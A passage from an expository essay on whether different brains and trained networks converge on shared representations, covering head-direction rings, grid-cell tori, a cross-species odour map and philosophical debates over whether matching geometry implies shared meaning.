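Seelig and Jayaraman (2015) found a bump like this in the fruit fly, in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a floating ball, whose movement controlled the scene on a surrounding screen. They used calcium imaging to record the activity of neurons in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. One group of neighbouring neurons was active at a time, and the activity moved around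 the doughnut as the fly turned.

The bump was not simply an image of the scene. A complex scene produced a single bump about 85 degrees wide, compared with 82 degrees for a single stripe, and two identical stripes also produced only one bump. The angle between the stripe and the bump varied from fly to fly.

In darkness, the bump still followed the fly's turns, though with growing errors. When the fly stood still in the dark, the network sometimes retained the fly's heading for more than 30 seconds. Seelig and Jayaraman acknowledged that this persistence might come from properties of individual cells rather than the connections between them.

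Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested the connections directly. They modified the neurons so that a laser could activate them, then used the laser to create an artificial bump of activity in tethered flying flies. The original bump faded as the new one grew, which would not happen if each cell maintained its own activity. After they turned the laser off, the artificial bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted gradually around the ring. Its responses best fitted a network with excitation between close neighbours and inhibition over long distances.

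During flight in darkness, however, the bump rarely followed the fly's turns, perhaps because tethering removed the normal sensation of turning. Other experiments identified the cells that move the bump in walking flies. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found neurons that respond to turns in only one direction and whose connections to the compass neurons could shift the bump. *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila* (2017) reports that flies need such neurons to track their heading properly in the dark, and that stimulating them shifts the heading signal predictably.

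### Inhibition in the fish

Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, found a similar bump in the hindbrain of zebrafish larvae about a week old. They held each larva's head still but left its tail free. In 31 fish, they typically found 50 to 100 neurons whose activity followed a circle. Two principal components captured about 80 per cent of the variance, as one would expect from a bump shaped like a sine wave, which needs only two dimensions in the toy code above. The neurons' positions in the brain roughly followed the same circle.

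A left or right swim moved the bump by about 47 degrees, close to the turn a freely swimming fish would make. Between swims, the bump stayed in place for tens of seconds. The fish never turned, and changing what they saw made no difference, so the network probably received copies of the brain's swimming commands. Petrucco and colleagues estimated each fish's heading from its tail movements. The estimated heading and the bump's position had a median correlation of −0.72, which is negative because the bump rotates in the opposite direction to the heading.

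The fish's ring is wired differently from the fly's. All its neurons are inhibitory, and electron microscopy suggests that each one inhibits those on the opposite side. This could stop the bump from spreading, but something outside the ring would have to provide excitation. Petrucco and colleagues suggest another brain region, the habenula, as a possible source.

### Counting loops in the mouse

In mammals, head-direction cells are spread over several brain regions, so there is no visible ring. Principal component analysis can also miss it, because a cell with a narrow peak in its response makes the ring bend through many dimensions. Topological data analysis avoids this problem by counting holes in the cloud of population responses:

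1. Place a ball around each response in the space.
2. Expand all the balls together, so that they gradually overlap.
3. Record the radius at which each hole appears and the radius at which it closes.
4. Keep the holes that last much longer than those in shuffled data.

In the toy example, neighbouring balls touch at a radius of 1 and enclose a hole, which closes at 1.41 when the balls meet in the middle. With 36 headings spaced 10 degrees apart, the hole would open at 0.12 and still close at 1.41. More samples therefore make a real loop easier to distinguish from a chance gap. The method also counts separate pieces and enclosed cavities, so it can tell several basic shapes apart.

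| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled disc | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Surface of a sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus (surface of a doughnut) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Topological analysis can start from a dissimilarity matrix, as in *Tracking the topology of neural manifolds across populations* (2025), but it treats many more representations as equivalent than RSA does. Stretching or bending a ring changes the distances between its points but not the number of loops.

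An analysis of electrode recordings from the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus in mice foraging in an open arena found one long-lasting loop. The analysis needed only a few dozen cells and no information about where the mice were facing. Position along the loop closely matched the measured angle of the head.

The same ring appeared during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when the mouse was not moving or seeing its surroundings. The heading signal wandered randomly around the ring, and activity that strayed from the ring tended to return. During non-REM sleep, the responses formed a cone, because the ring expanded and shrank as overall activity rose and fell. The angle around the cone still corresponded to a heading.

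These results strongly suggest an attractor, but they don't show its wiring. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between mammalian head-direction cells.

### What the ring does not show

Finding a ring in all three animals is no evidence of convergence, because heading is circular. If a code changes smoothly with heading and gives every heading its own response, a full turn must trace a closed loop that never crosses itself. A camera rotating on a tripod would normally produce such a loop in the space of its pixel values. Any smooth and unambiguous code would produce a ring, so the likelihood ratio used earlier is 1.

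But the camera's ring would disappear in the dark, while the animals' rings persist without the input that normally determines heading. This persistence does need an explanation.

| | Fruit fly | Zebrafish larva | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers found the ring | directly, in the anatomy | principal components and anatomy | counting loops |
| Persistence | over 30 seconds at rest in the dark | tens of seconds between swims | throughout REM sleep |
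| Likely wiring | local excitation, long-range inhibition | inhibition between opposite sides | unknown |

*A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* cites work in which the fish's heading cells received visual input, as the fly's do, in a flexible way that appears to be the same in principle in both animals. Before that work, the role of vision had seemed to differ between them.

### Inherited or evolved separately

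Flies and vertebrates may have evolved these networks separately, which would be an example of convergent evolution. The difference in wiring supports this view but does not settle it, because an inherited circuit could have changed greatly since the two lineages split. The layout varies even among insects, whose central brain structures are highly conserved. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* notes that the compass neurons form a ring in fruit flies but an arc in locusts and bees.

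Seelig and Jayaraman cite Strausfeld and Hirth, who proposed in 2013 that there is a deep homology between the insect central complex, which includes the ellipsoid body, and the vertebrate basal ganglia. Even if this proposal is correct, it would not directly explain why the heading networks match, because the fish's network is in the hindbrain and the mouse recordings came from the thalamus.

Inheritance more plausibly explains the similarity between fish and mice. The dorsal tegmental nucleus, an early stage of the mammalian heading pathway, develops from the same segment of the hindbrain as the fish's network. Both consist of inhibitory neurons and connect to the same neighbouring structure.

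If the fly and vertebrate networks did evolve separately, they are probably similar because both animals need to remember an angle and update it during turns, and a ring attractor is a natural way to do this. Kim and colleagues also point out that local excitation with long-range inhibition occurs in many brain areas and many kinds of animal, so the necessary components may have been available more than once. This does not imply a similar pressure towards one representation of objects or scenes.

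### From a ring to a torus

One neural code for position in a room forms a torus, even though position itself is not circular. Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex of mammals, each fire at many places that together form a hexagonal lattice. They are grouped into modules, and cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation but different offsets. When a rat walks one full spacing along an axis of the lattice, every cell in the module returns to its original firing rate. The population response therefore repeats in two directions, as *Hexagons all the way down* explains. Joining the opposite edges of one repeating tile makes a torus.

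Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded 65 to 149 grid cells in each of six modules across three rats. As the rats moved around an open arena, the activity in every module had the shape of a torus, with one connected piece, two loops and one cavity. Gardner and colleagues stress that this shape does not come from the arena, since a flat floor has no holes. But it does follow from the repeating pattern in which grid cells fire, so this result alone is little evidence of how the brain produces that pattern.

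Their other tests are more informative. On a track shaped like a wagon wheel, the lattices were distorted but the torus remained. It was also present in five modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. Individual cells kept roughly the same positions on the torus, and their activity maps in the arena had correlations of about 0.8 with those on the track or in sleep. These results favour the explanation that the network generates the torus internally.

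*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in the grid cell activity of mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed, even though they could move in only one dimension. However, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, conclude from real data and a simple model that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear in topological analysis.

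### Networks trained to navigate

Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether navigation itself tends to produce grid cells, because the networks share no ancestry with rats. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained networks to work out their position from their velocity, a task called path integration. Some units developed grid-like patterns, while others responded near borders or in parallel bands, as some entorhinal neurons do.

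In the same year, Banino and colleagues reported grid-like units in a larger navigation network. Dorrell and Whittington treat both results cautiously in their review, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026). Cueva and Wei's grids were often square instead of hexagonal, and critics have argued that Banino and colleagues' units were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise.

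Sorscher and colleagues later obtained hexagonal grids by training networks to predict the activity of simulated place cells, which fire around one location. Each simulated cell's response was positive near that location and negative in the area surrounding it. In *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete objected that the grids depended on such design choices and did not follow from path integration alone.

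A short calculation shows why the surround matters. Suppose that the centre is a Gaussian of width 1 and the surround is one of width 2 with the same total strength. The cell's response at spatial frequency *k* is then proportional to

e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²).

This is zero at *k* = 0 and peaks at about *k* = 0.96, a wave that repeats every 6.5 units. The training target therefore favours a particular spacing before the network learns anything. Without the surround, only the first term remains. It is greatest at *k* = 0, so the target favours no particular spacing. Real place cells are more like this simpler case.

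Sorscher and colleagues published a rebuttal, and the critics answered it twice. Dorrell and Whittington think the need for carefully chosen parameters is not fatal, since the brain could use those parameters too. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), the learning rate and the limit on the size of each training step determined whether grids were hexagonal or square. Grids appeared even in a network without memory, which could not integrate its path. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) found hexagons across several designs, but only by requiring that moving the same distance in any direction change the network's state by the same amount.

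The dispute has since narrowed to which constraints are necessary. Models that only encode position efficiently can produce hexagonal grids, but some of these grids are rotated by 30 degrees relative to others, whereas the grids in a real module share one orientation. Adding path integration aligns them. If all the cells in a module have shifted copies of one lattice, the same rule can update their activity after a step north from any location.

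Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells arise from a combination of path integration, an accurate code for position and biological limits, such as firing rates that must stay low and cannot be negative. They know of only two models in which several modules emerge as the best solution, one from their own group and one from Schaeffer's. Both use an objective that stops rewarding the network for separating two places once its responses to them are clearly different. The models' success is reasonable evidence that the task contributes to the pattern, but it is less impressive than a prediction made in advance would be, because researchers developed the models knowing what grid cells look like.

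The networks also differ from the brain in how they update position. In mammals, cells tuned to both grid position and direction appear to shift the activity, much as the turning neurons do in flies. In standard trained networks, the band-like units do this instead, and a network can track its position without its grid units. Dorrell and Whittington describe an analysis in which these networks divide movement into two directions and track each with a ring attractor. A trained network can therefore have the rat's grid pattern but track position with a different mechanism, one that resembles the fly's and that nobody built in.

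## A map of smells trained on people and tested on other animals

An animal's heading is circular, so researchers knew what shape to look for in the brain, but they have no such guide for smell. No simple property of a molecule determines its smell in the way that frequency largely determines a sound's pitch. A small change in structure can make a molecule smell quite different, and molecules with little in common can smell alike.

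In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to predict the words people use for a molecule's smell, and called its embedding the principal odour map. A second study then used this embedding, which is itself the proposed common format, to predict how mice and insects respond to smells.

### From structure to smell

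The network is a graph neural network, which treats a molecule as a set of points (atoms) joined by links (bonds). It works as follows:

1. Each atom starts with a vector that describes it, including its element and the number of hydrogen atoms attached to it.
2. The network updates each atom's vector using the vectors of the atoms bonded to it. Repeating this step spreads information further along the molecule.
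3. It combines the atoms' vectors into one vector for the whole molecule, which further layers reduce to 256 numbers.
4. A final layer uses these numbers to predict which of 138 words, such as "creamy" or "grassy", apply to the smell.

The 256 numbers give a molecule's position on the map. Lee and colleagues trained the network on about 5,000 molecules from two databases of flavours and fragrances. Molecules with similar descriptions tended to end up close together, even when their structures differed.

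To test the network on unfamiliar molecules, the researchers had a panel of at least 15 trained people rate the smells of 400 of them using 55 words. They dropped 77 molecules, mostly because the smell was too weak or the sample was probably contaminated. For 53 per cent of the remaining 323, the network's prediction was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's rating was. A random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that used standard chemical features was closer than the median panellist for 41 per cent.

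With 323 molecules, 53 per cent is not clearly different from 50, so the network was about as good as a typical panellist. That is still impressive, because the network received only each molecule's structure, while the panellists smelled the samples. But a model trained on general descriptions can match an average more easily than one person with individual quirks can.

The harder test used 41 sets of three molecules. In each set, two molecules were compared with a third, and the one less similar to it in structure smelled more like it. The network predicted this in 50 per cent of the sets and the random forest in 19 per cent. Some of the remaining errors in such work may come from contaminated samples. Lee and colleagues analysed 50 of their samples and found that a contaminant caused the smell in 15. One smelled buttery only because it contained diacetyl, a compound well known for that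 smell.

### Sixteen datasets

In *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023) kept the trained map fixed and used it to predict responses in 16 datasets, 11 of them from insects.

| Species | Datasets | What the experimenters measured |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | descriptions of smells, responses of eight smell receptors |
| Mouse | 2 | activity in the olfactory bulb and the piriform cortex |
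| Fruit fly | 3 | receptors, sensory neurons, attraction and avoidance |
| Mosquitoes | 4 | receptors, effectiveness of repellents |
| Bristletails, firebrat, leaf insect | 4 | receptors, sensory neurons |

For most datasets, the researchers trained random forests to predict the responses from the map, so these are non-linear encoding models. For comparison, they trained other random forests on generic chemical descriptions. These descriptions came from Mordred, a program that calculates many properties of each molecule, and from "fingerprints", which record the fragments a molecule contains. Scores ran from 0 for random predictions to 100 for perfect ones.

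The map matched or beat the generic descriptions in nearly all the datasets. Qian and colleagues plot the margins but don't give the numbers, and the error bars show how much each margin varied between repeated runs of the analysis. In their reply to the referees, they report a significant advantage over Mordred in the mouse olfactory bulb (*p* < 0.00005), based on 100 random samplings of one dataset. Repeated runs on the same data give little evidence about whether the advantage would hold for new odours or other mice. Some of the insect datasets are also very small, with 35 to 38 molecules.

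Control tests showed that the map is not just a better description of molecules in general. It was not consistently better than the generic descriptions at predicting properties unrelated to smell, such as solubility in water. It did worse than them for five human receptors with other functions, including receptors for serotonin and dopamine.

Inheritance is also an unlikely explanation, because insects and mammals evolved their smell receptors separately and the receptors work differently. Qian and colleagues conclude that these animals' olfactory systems converged on a shared representation.

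### Predicting responses without sharing a geometry

The predictions do not show that the species arrange smells in the same way. The decision trees in a random forest use only whether a number is above or below a threshold, so the forest would do equally well with systems A and C from the toy example, as would a linear regression without a penalty. Good predictions for a mosquito receptor and a mouse neuron could also depend on entirely different dimensions of the map, as with human and macaque cortex.

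The random forest results show that the chemical features that matter to human noses also matter to other animals' noses. This is a weaker claim than saying the species share a geometry of smell. Even for people, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map to the embedding before using distances to predict how similar two smells seem.

Qian and colleagues did compare distances directly, as in RSA, for one dataset, the recordings from the mouse piriform cortex. But they averaged the results across parts of the brain and sets of odours, although the original experiment had found that the geometry differs between those parts of the brain.

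### How mice arrange odours

*Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odor space* (Pashkovski, Iurilli and colleagues, 2020) used calcium imaging in awake mice to record from the piriform cortex, the main target of signals from the olfactory bulb. The mice smelled three sets of 22 odours each. The first set contained very different molecules, the second contained six groups of similar ones, and the third systematically varied the length of the carbon chain and the functional group (a small cluster of atoms that makes a molecule a ketone, an ester, an aldehyde or an acid).

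Neural distances followed chemical distances closely within groups of similar molecules but only weakly within groups of very different molecules. The neural distances were also similar across mice. The researchers could identify an odour from one mouse's responses more often than chance, using only the relations among odours in other mice.

For the third set, signals arriving from the bulb were organised mainly by chain length, while responses in the deeper layer of the cortex were organised mainly by functional group. Some relations reversed between the two. Short-chain aldehydes and esters evoked more similar responses than long-chain ones in the bulb, but less similar ones in the cortex.

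The cortical arrangement better matched the mice's sense of similarity, which the researchers measured by testing whether a mouse that had grown used to one odour also lost interest in another. Repeated exposure to a mixture of short-chain aldehydes and ketones also changed the arrangement, making the cortical responses to the two kinds of molecule more alike.

Flies may also represent the similarity between odours differently at different stages of processing. In *A Combined Perceptual, Physico-Chemical, and Imaging Approach to ‘Odour-Distances’*, two odours that flies treated as similar evoked distinct activity in the sensory neurons but overlapping activity in the projection neurons, the next stage.

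A single map cannot match the geometry of both the olfactory bulb and the cortex if their geometries differ. Yet Qian and colleagues found no clear pattern in how well the map predicted early and late stages of processing. This would be expected if much of the map's predictive success came from flexible fitting rather than a matching geometry.

### Random wiring that preserves similarity

The agreement between mice is surprising given how the piriform cortex is wired. Each glomerulus, a small cluster in the bulb, collects signals from one type of receptor. Each piriform neuron receives input from an apparently random set of glomeruli. The same odour should therefore activate different cells in two mice, or in the two halves of one mouse's brain.

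A simplified model shows how relations among odours can survive this. Suppose each cortical neuron adds up the activity *xⱼ* of all the glomeruli, with a coin toss deciding whether each counts as positive or negative. Let *y* and *y′* be the neuron's responses to two odours. Averaged over many neurons,

average of *y y′* = Σ *xⱼ x′ⱼ*.

The products of different glomeruli cancel out, which leaves the dot product of the two patterns in the bulb. For example, suppose lemon activates two glomeruli with strengths (2, 1) and orange activates them with strengths (1, 2). If a neuron gives both glomeruli the same sign, the product of its responses to the two smells is 9. If it gives them opposite signs, the product is −1. The average is 4, which equals the dot product in the bulb, 2 × 1 + 1 × 2. Another brain with different coin tosses would reach almost the same value if it had enough neurons.

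Real neurons have thresholds, which complicates this. The Simons Foundation (2020) describes theoretical work in which sparse random connections made neural responses to similar odours less similar, which helps an animal tell the odours apart. Critics objected that an animal could not use such a code to generalise from one odour to another.

Schaffer, Stettler and colleagues (2018) answered this objection in *Odor Perception on the Two Sides of the Brain*, using imaging and a mathematical model. They found that correlations between odours persist from the bulb to the piriform cortex. In their model, two differently wired brains could agree about the quality of a range of odours. Telling odours apart and sorting them took far fewer neurons than the piriform cortex contains, but generalising consistently might need all of them. Two people would not have to learn every smell together, because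 "a little bit of common experience" is enough, as Schaffer explains in the Kavli Foundation's *A Rose is a Rose is a Rose*.

The argument also applies to flies, in which neurons called Kenyon cells each receive input from a small, largely random set of glomeruli. But random wiring preserves the relations between smells in its input, even those peculiar to one species. It can explain why two mice with the same receptors agree, but a mouse and a fly would agree only if their different receptors produced similar relations.

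Random wiring is also only part of the explanation in mice. When Pashkovski and colleagues passed the recorded signals from the bulb through a simulated random network, the network preserved many of the relations seen in the cortex but did not reproduce the strong clustering or the reversals. When they blocked the piriform neurons from signalling to one another, the cortical geometry became more like that of the bulb, so connections within the cortex must cause much of the rearrangement.

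The review *Wider Than the Sky* argues that the piriform cortex has no fixed map, partly because its responses to odours drift over time. But the responses of individual cells can drift without changing the relations among odours, just as two randomly wired brains can share those relations without sharing any cells.

### Metabolism as a possible cause

If very different animals represent smells alike, they may be responding to the same regularities in nature. Qian and colleagues propose that these regularities come from metabolism, the chemical reactions of living things. A ripening fruit or a rotting carcass releases molecules that metabolic reactions turn into one another, and many animals benefit from recognising ripeness or decay. Systems that learn separately could then arrive at similar relations between smells, as in the co-occurrence argument for AI models.

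They tested this with a database of known reactions in 17 species, including plants and microbes. They defined the metabolic distance between two molecules as the smallest number of reactions needed to turn one into the other, then compared it with distance on the odour map and with two measures of structural difference.

| Distance measure | Correlation with metabolic distance | Variance left unexplained |
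|---|---|---|
| Odour map | 0.93 | 14% |
| Fingerprints, counting fragments | 0.80 | 36% |
| Fingerprints, presence of fragments only | 0.71 | 50% |

A single reaction can change a molecule's structure greatly but barely move it on the map. Sequences of reactions also followed straighter paths on the map than in spaces based on molecular structure.

Qian and colleagues then examined 214 molecules found in 303 essential oils. Pairs of molecules from the same oil were closer together on the map than other pairs, and the effect was about twice as large as with structural distance. In one such pair from rose oil and another from orange oil, the two molecules had very different structures but were products of the same metabolic pathway.

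The essential oil result may have a simpler explanation. People often name smells after their sources, so molecules that occur together in oranges are likely to get the label "orange" or "citrus". A network trained on those labels would place them together even if no animal's nose responded to them similarly. Responses from other animals would avoid this problem. Qian and colleagues report a similar pattern in such data but acknowledge that the mouse dataset included only 15 usable pairs of molecules.

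Metabolism could also shape odour geometry more directly. Wachowiak, Acquah and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid nasal metabolism organizes the neural representation of odors* that enzymes in the noses of awake mice convert some inhaled molecules into other odorous molecules quickly enough to affect perception. An odour and its metabolic product can then evoke overlapping responses because both are present in the nose. This would link metabolism to similarity in smell even if the animal had not adapted to which molecules occur together in nature.

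### Commercial interests and independent tests

Google Research funded both studies of the odour map, and several of the researchers later joined Osmo, a company commercialising the technology. Qian and colleagues disclose that Osmo holds related patents. Lee and colleagues did not release the code for training their network, and withheld about 45 per cent of the chemical structures in the panel test. This makes independent tests more valuable, though it does not make the results wrong.

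In *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the central result for human smell with OpenPOM, an open-source version of the map. They measured how often a network scores a molecule with a given smell label above one without it. OpenPOM reached 0.888, close to the original's 0.894. A general chemistry model reached 0.899 after further training on smell, but only 0.841 when its chemical embedding stayed fixed. Training the embedding on descriptions of smells therefore improves predictions, even in a network with a different design from the original.

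Han and colleagues also tested the map on mirror-image molecules, which have the same atoms and bonds but sometimes smell different. One form of carvone, for example, smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. OpenPOM gave identical predictions for both members of all 11 pairs tested. The chemistry model, which also receives the three-dimensional shape, distinguished them, but when a smell label applied to only one molecule in a pair, it chose the correct molecule only 56 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would.

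*Beyond Predictive Accuracy* (2026) argues that learned embeddings deserve credit only for improvements over strong conventional descriptions, which already capture some of what matters for smell. The paper covers general chemistry models, not the odour map. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) points out that the map gives positions for single molecules but no rule for combining them. Most natural smells are mixtures, so how an animal represents the smell of an orange may depend on interactions that the map omits.

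These tests concern human smell, so they leave the claim about other species open. A better test of that claim would expose people, mice and flies to the same odours at controlled concentrations, then compare the distances among their responses without fitting a new model to each species. It would need to measure responses at several stages of processing, since results from the olfactory bulb may differ from those from the cortex.

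## Whether a shared geometry amounts to a shared meaning

If people, mice and flies all arranged smells in the same way, a fly's response to vinegar would have the same position among the fly's other responses as a person's response has among the person's. Philosophers disagree about whether the two responses would have the same meaning. The dispute goes back to the 1980s and 1990s and led to an early version of representational similarity analysis.

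### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland was a leading advocate of connectionism, which models the mind as a neural network. *Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso, Cottrell and Keeley, 2012) traces this role to a paper he published in 1986. Churchland proposed that a concept is a position, or a small region, in a space of neural activity, and that similar concepts are close together. In his simplified example, faces are points in a three-dimensional space, with dimensions such as nose width. He thought the real space probably had at least twenty dimensions.

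Churchland (2009), in *Neurosemantics*, describes a long-standing problem for any such theory, which is how to map one person's concepts onto another's while preserving their meaning. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, restate an objection they had first made in 1992, that his account cannot solve it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space.
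2. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions stand for the same properties.
3. A person's dimensions depend on what that person believes, and no two people have exactly the same beliefs.
4. Positions in two people's spaces are therefore not comparable, unless we already know which dimensions have the same meaning. But sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

For example, one person may believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension that the second person's lacks, and Churchland's account does not determine how much this difference matters.

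### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, rejected the second premise. They agreed that a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts, but argued that these relations can be compared without shared dimensions. On their view, points in two spaces represent the same thing if each has the same distances to the other points in its own space. This is close to Shepard and Chipman's idea, applied to networks. Laakso and Cottrell tested it by correlating the distances in one network with those in another, much as RSA does.

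They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data for each sample were measurements of light at different wavelengths. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways:

| Encoding | Input units | What the units receive |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 12 | one number for each of 12 wavelengths |
| Binary | 96 | the same 12 numbers, each as eight binary digits |
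| Gaussian | 60 | the same 12 numbers, each as a bump of activity across five units |
| Sequential | 3 | the digits of the sample's place in a list ordered by colour |

Five networks learned from each encoding, and each network had three hidden units between input and output. The distances among hidden-unit patterns correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding, and above 0.8 across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings. In a second experiment, these distances correlated at 0.93 on average between networks with three to ten hidden units. They correlated at only 0.2 to 0.3 with the distances among the networks' own inputs, so the networks had not simply copied the input.

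The evidence about different senses is weaker. The real and Gaussian inputs already correlated with each other at nearly 1, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the others, and networks that used it matched the rest less well. In the second experiment, these networks correlated with those that used the real encoding at only about 0.3, a low value that Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

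The shared colour labels may also explain much of the match. Suppose two networks each put the samples into five tight clusters of equal size, one per colour. Suppose also that the distances between clusters vary by about 20 per cent around their average, independently in each network. The expected correlation is still about 0.83, because a fifth of all pairs have the same colour and so are close together in both networks. A correlation above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two networks match in, say, whether they place purple closer to blue or to red.

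### Neural spaces and semantic spaces

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's result a decisive answer to the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space: semantic space, where each dimension stands for a property, such as the width of a nose, and neural space, where each dimension is the activity of one neuron. Matching neural states between brains of different sizes does not establish that the matched states have the same content, and Fodor and Lepore found no argument for that further step.

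They also argued that concepts can differ even when one space fits inside another. Suppose one person thinks of rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight. Another person uses these three dimensions plus a fourth, animacy, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The two agree on every dimension they share, but it would be odd to say that they have the same concept of a rock.

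This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that a smaller space can be compared with part of a larger one. It is less effective against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, because the belief about animacy would change the distance between rock and turtle and so lower the correlation. However, the measure has no threshold above which two people count as sharing a concept.

Fodor and Lepore doubt that similarity could replace sameness of meaning, because things are similar only in particular respects. Cats are like leopards because both are felines, and leopards are like explosions because both are dangerous, but cats are not like explosions. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without a tiger, but an animal needs to respond to the two very differently. A distance in an embedding combines many such respects into one number.

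In *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, Goldstone and Rogosky (2002) argue that two people's concepts can correspond without being identical. If John believes that mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows that they grow from spores, their concepts of a mushroom differ, but they correspond if they have matching roles among each person's other concepts. Correspondence is stricter than similarity, since John's concept of an alligator is similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile but corresponds to her concept of an alligator.

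Their program, ABSURDIST, looks for such pairs using only the distances within each system, as later methods of unpaired translation do. In simulations with 0.3 per cent noise, it matched every item correctly less than half the time with three items, 74 per cent of the time with five and 92 per cent with fifteen. Larger systems were easier because each item had a more distinctive set of distances. But doubling the noise reduced the success rate for fifteen items to 17 per cent, and real people's concepts probably differ by much more than that amount of noise.

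### One geometry, several meanings

Even a perfect match of distances can leave the pairing undecided, as with the rectangle in the toy example. Suppose four hues are at the corners of a square, in the order red, yellow, green and blue, with neighbouring hues 1.41 apart and opposite hues 2 apart. Eight of the 24 ways to pair these corners with those of an identical square preserve every distance. One of the eight swaps red and green but leaves yellow and blue in place. Without labels, nobody could tell from the distances which corner was red.

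This ambiguity disappears when the arrangement is asymmetric. For example, if yellow moves slightly towards red, so that it is 1.22 from red and 1.64 from green, only one of the 24 pairings still preserves every distance.

The distances still do not determine what the points represent. Four towns with pairwise distances of 122, 141, 141, 164, 200 and 202 kilometres would fit the irregular figure as well as the hues do. This is also a problem for Churchland's later view. According to *Harper's Fishing Nets*, a review of his book *Plato's Camera*, he came to believe that the brain learns high-dimensional maps of objective features of the world. If a map represents whatever has the same structure, the figure represents the towns as much as the hues.

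A causal link could settle the matter, since coloured light produces the activity and the towns do not. Comparisons of brains already rely on such links, because the experimenter knows which picture evoked each response. Goldstone and Rogosky found that outside information also makes internal relations more useful. In a noisy system of fifteen items, ABSURDIST matched 31 per cent correctly on its own. A strong hint about one pair would have raised this to at most 36 per cent if it had helped only that pair, but the actual gain was much larger.

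Explaining meaning by causal links also raises problems. Fodor and Lepore ask why, if a link to red things can give a dimension its meaning, a link to dogs could not do the same for the concept of a dog. Positions in a space would then be unnecessary. A response also has several causes. An animal that activates a macaque neuron usually has a characteristic shape, so the causal link alone may not determine whether the neuron represents animals or shapes.

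Some philosophers think that meaning depends partly on facts outside the head. Goldstone and Rogosky describe Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but is chemically different. A person there could be in the same internal state as someone on Earth, yet the two would be thinking about different liquids. If Putnam is right, even perfect measurements of both brains would not be enough to show that the two people shared a meaning.

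### Information that an animal does not use

Systems can also agree in format, information or use. Format is how a system arranges its responses, information is what an observer could learn from them, and use is what the system's own later stages do with them. Systems A and C from the toy example contain the same information in different formats. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* describes a dissimilarity matrix as a summary of how well stimuli can be told apart, which leaves out the roles of individual neurons. The matrix therefore omits much of what determines how later stages use the responses.

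Suppose an animal has system A's responses and flees whenever the second number, which encodes size, is above 0.5. It flees from elephants and ships. A researcher could decode animacy perfectly from the first number, which accounts for most of the variance, but that number has no effect on what the animal does. Another animal might have the same responses, giving an RSA score of 1 between the two, but use only the first number and flee from mice and elephants.

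Fodor and Lepore make a similar point about whole brains. A pattern of activity that triggers flight in a small brain might not have that function if the same neurons were part of a larger brain, because its effects would depend on what else those neurons were connected to.

Weiskopf (2020), in *Concept empiricism and the vehicles of thought*, applies this kind of caution to the theory that people think by reactivating perceptual representations. Supporters of the theory cite studies in which perceptual areas are active while people categorise or reason. Weiskopf argues that this evidence is not enough, because the brain's causal structure spreads activity widely through perceptual and other systems during such tasks, so some of the activity could be a by-product.

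Decoding faces the same problem, since the researcher supplies the decoder and the animal's brain may contain nothing like it. The rest of the brain gets its visual information from the retina, so a sufficiently powerful decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but few people would conclude that the retina has a concept of a dog.

In an intervention experiment, researchers change the activity and observe the effect on behaviour. In the example, changing the first animal's response to a mouse from (0, 0) to (4, 0) would have no effect, whereas changing it to (0, 1) would make the animal flee. In real macaques, electrically stimulating motion-sensitive neurons can shift an animal's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving. Unlike decoding alone, this provides evidence that the judgement depends on those neurons.

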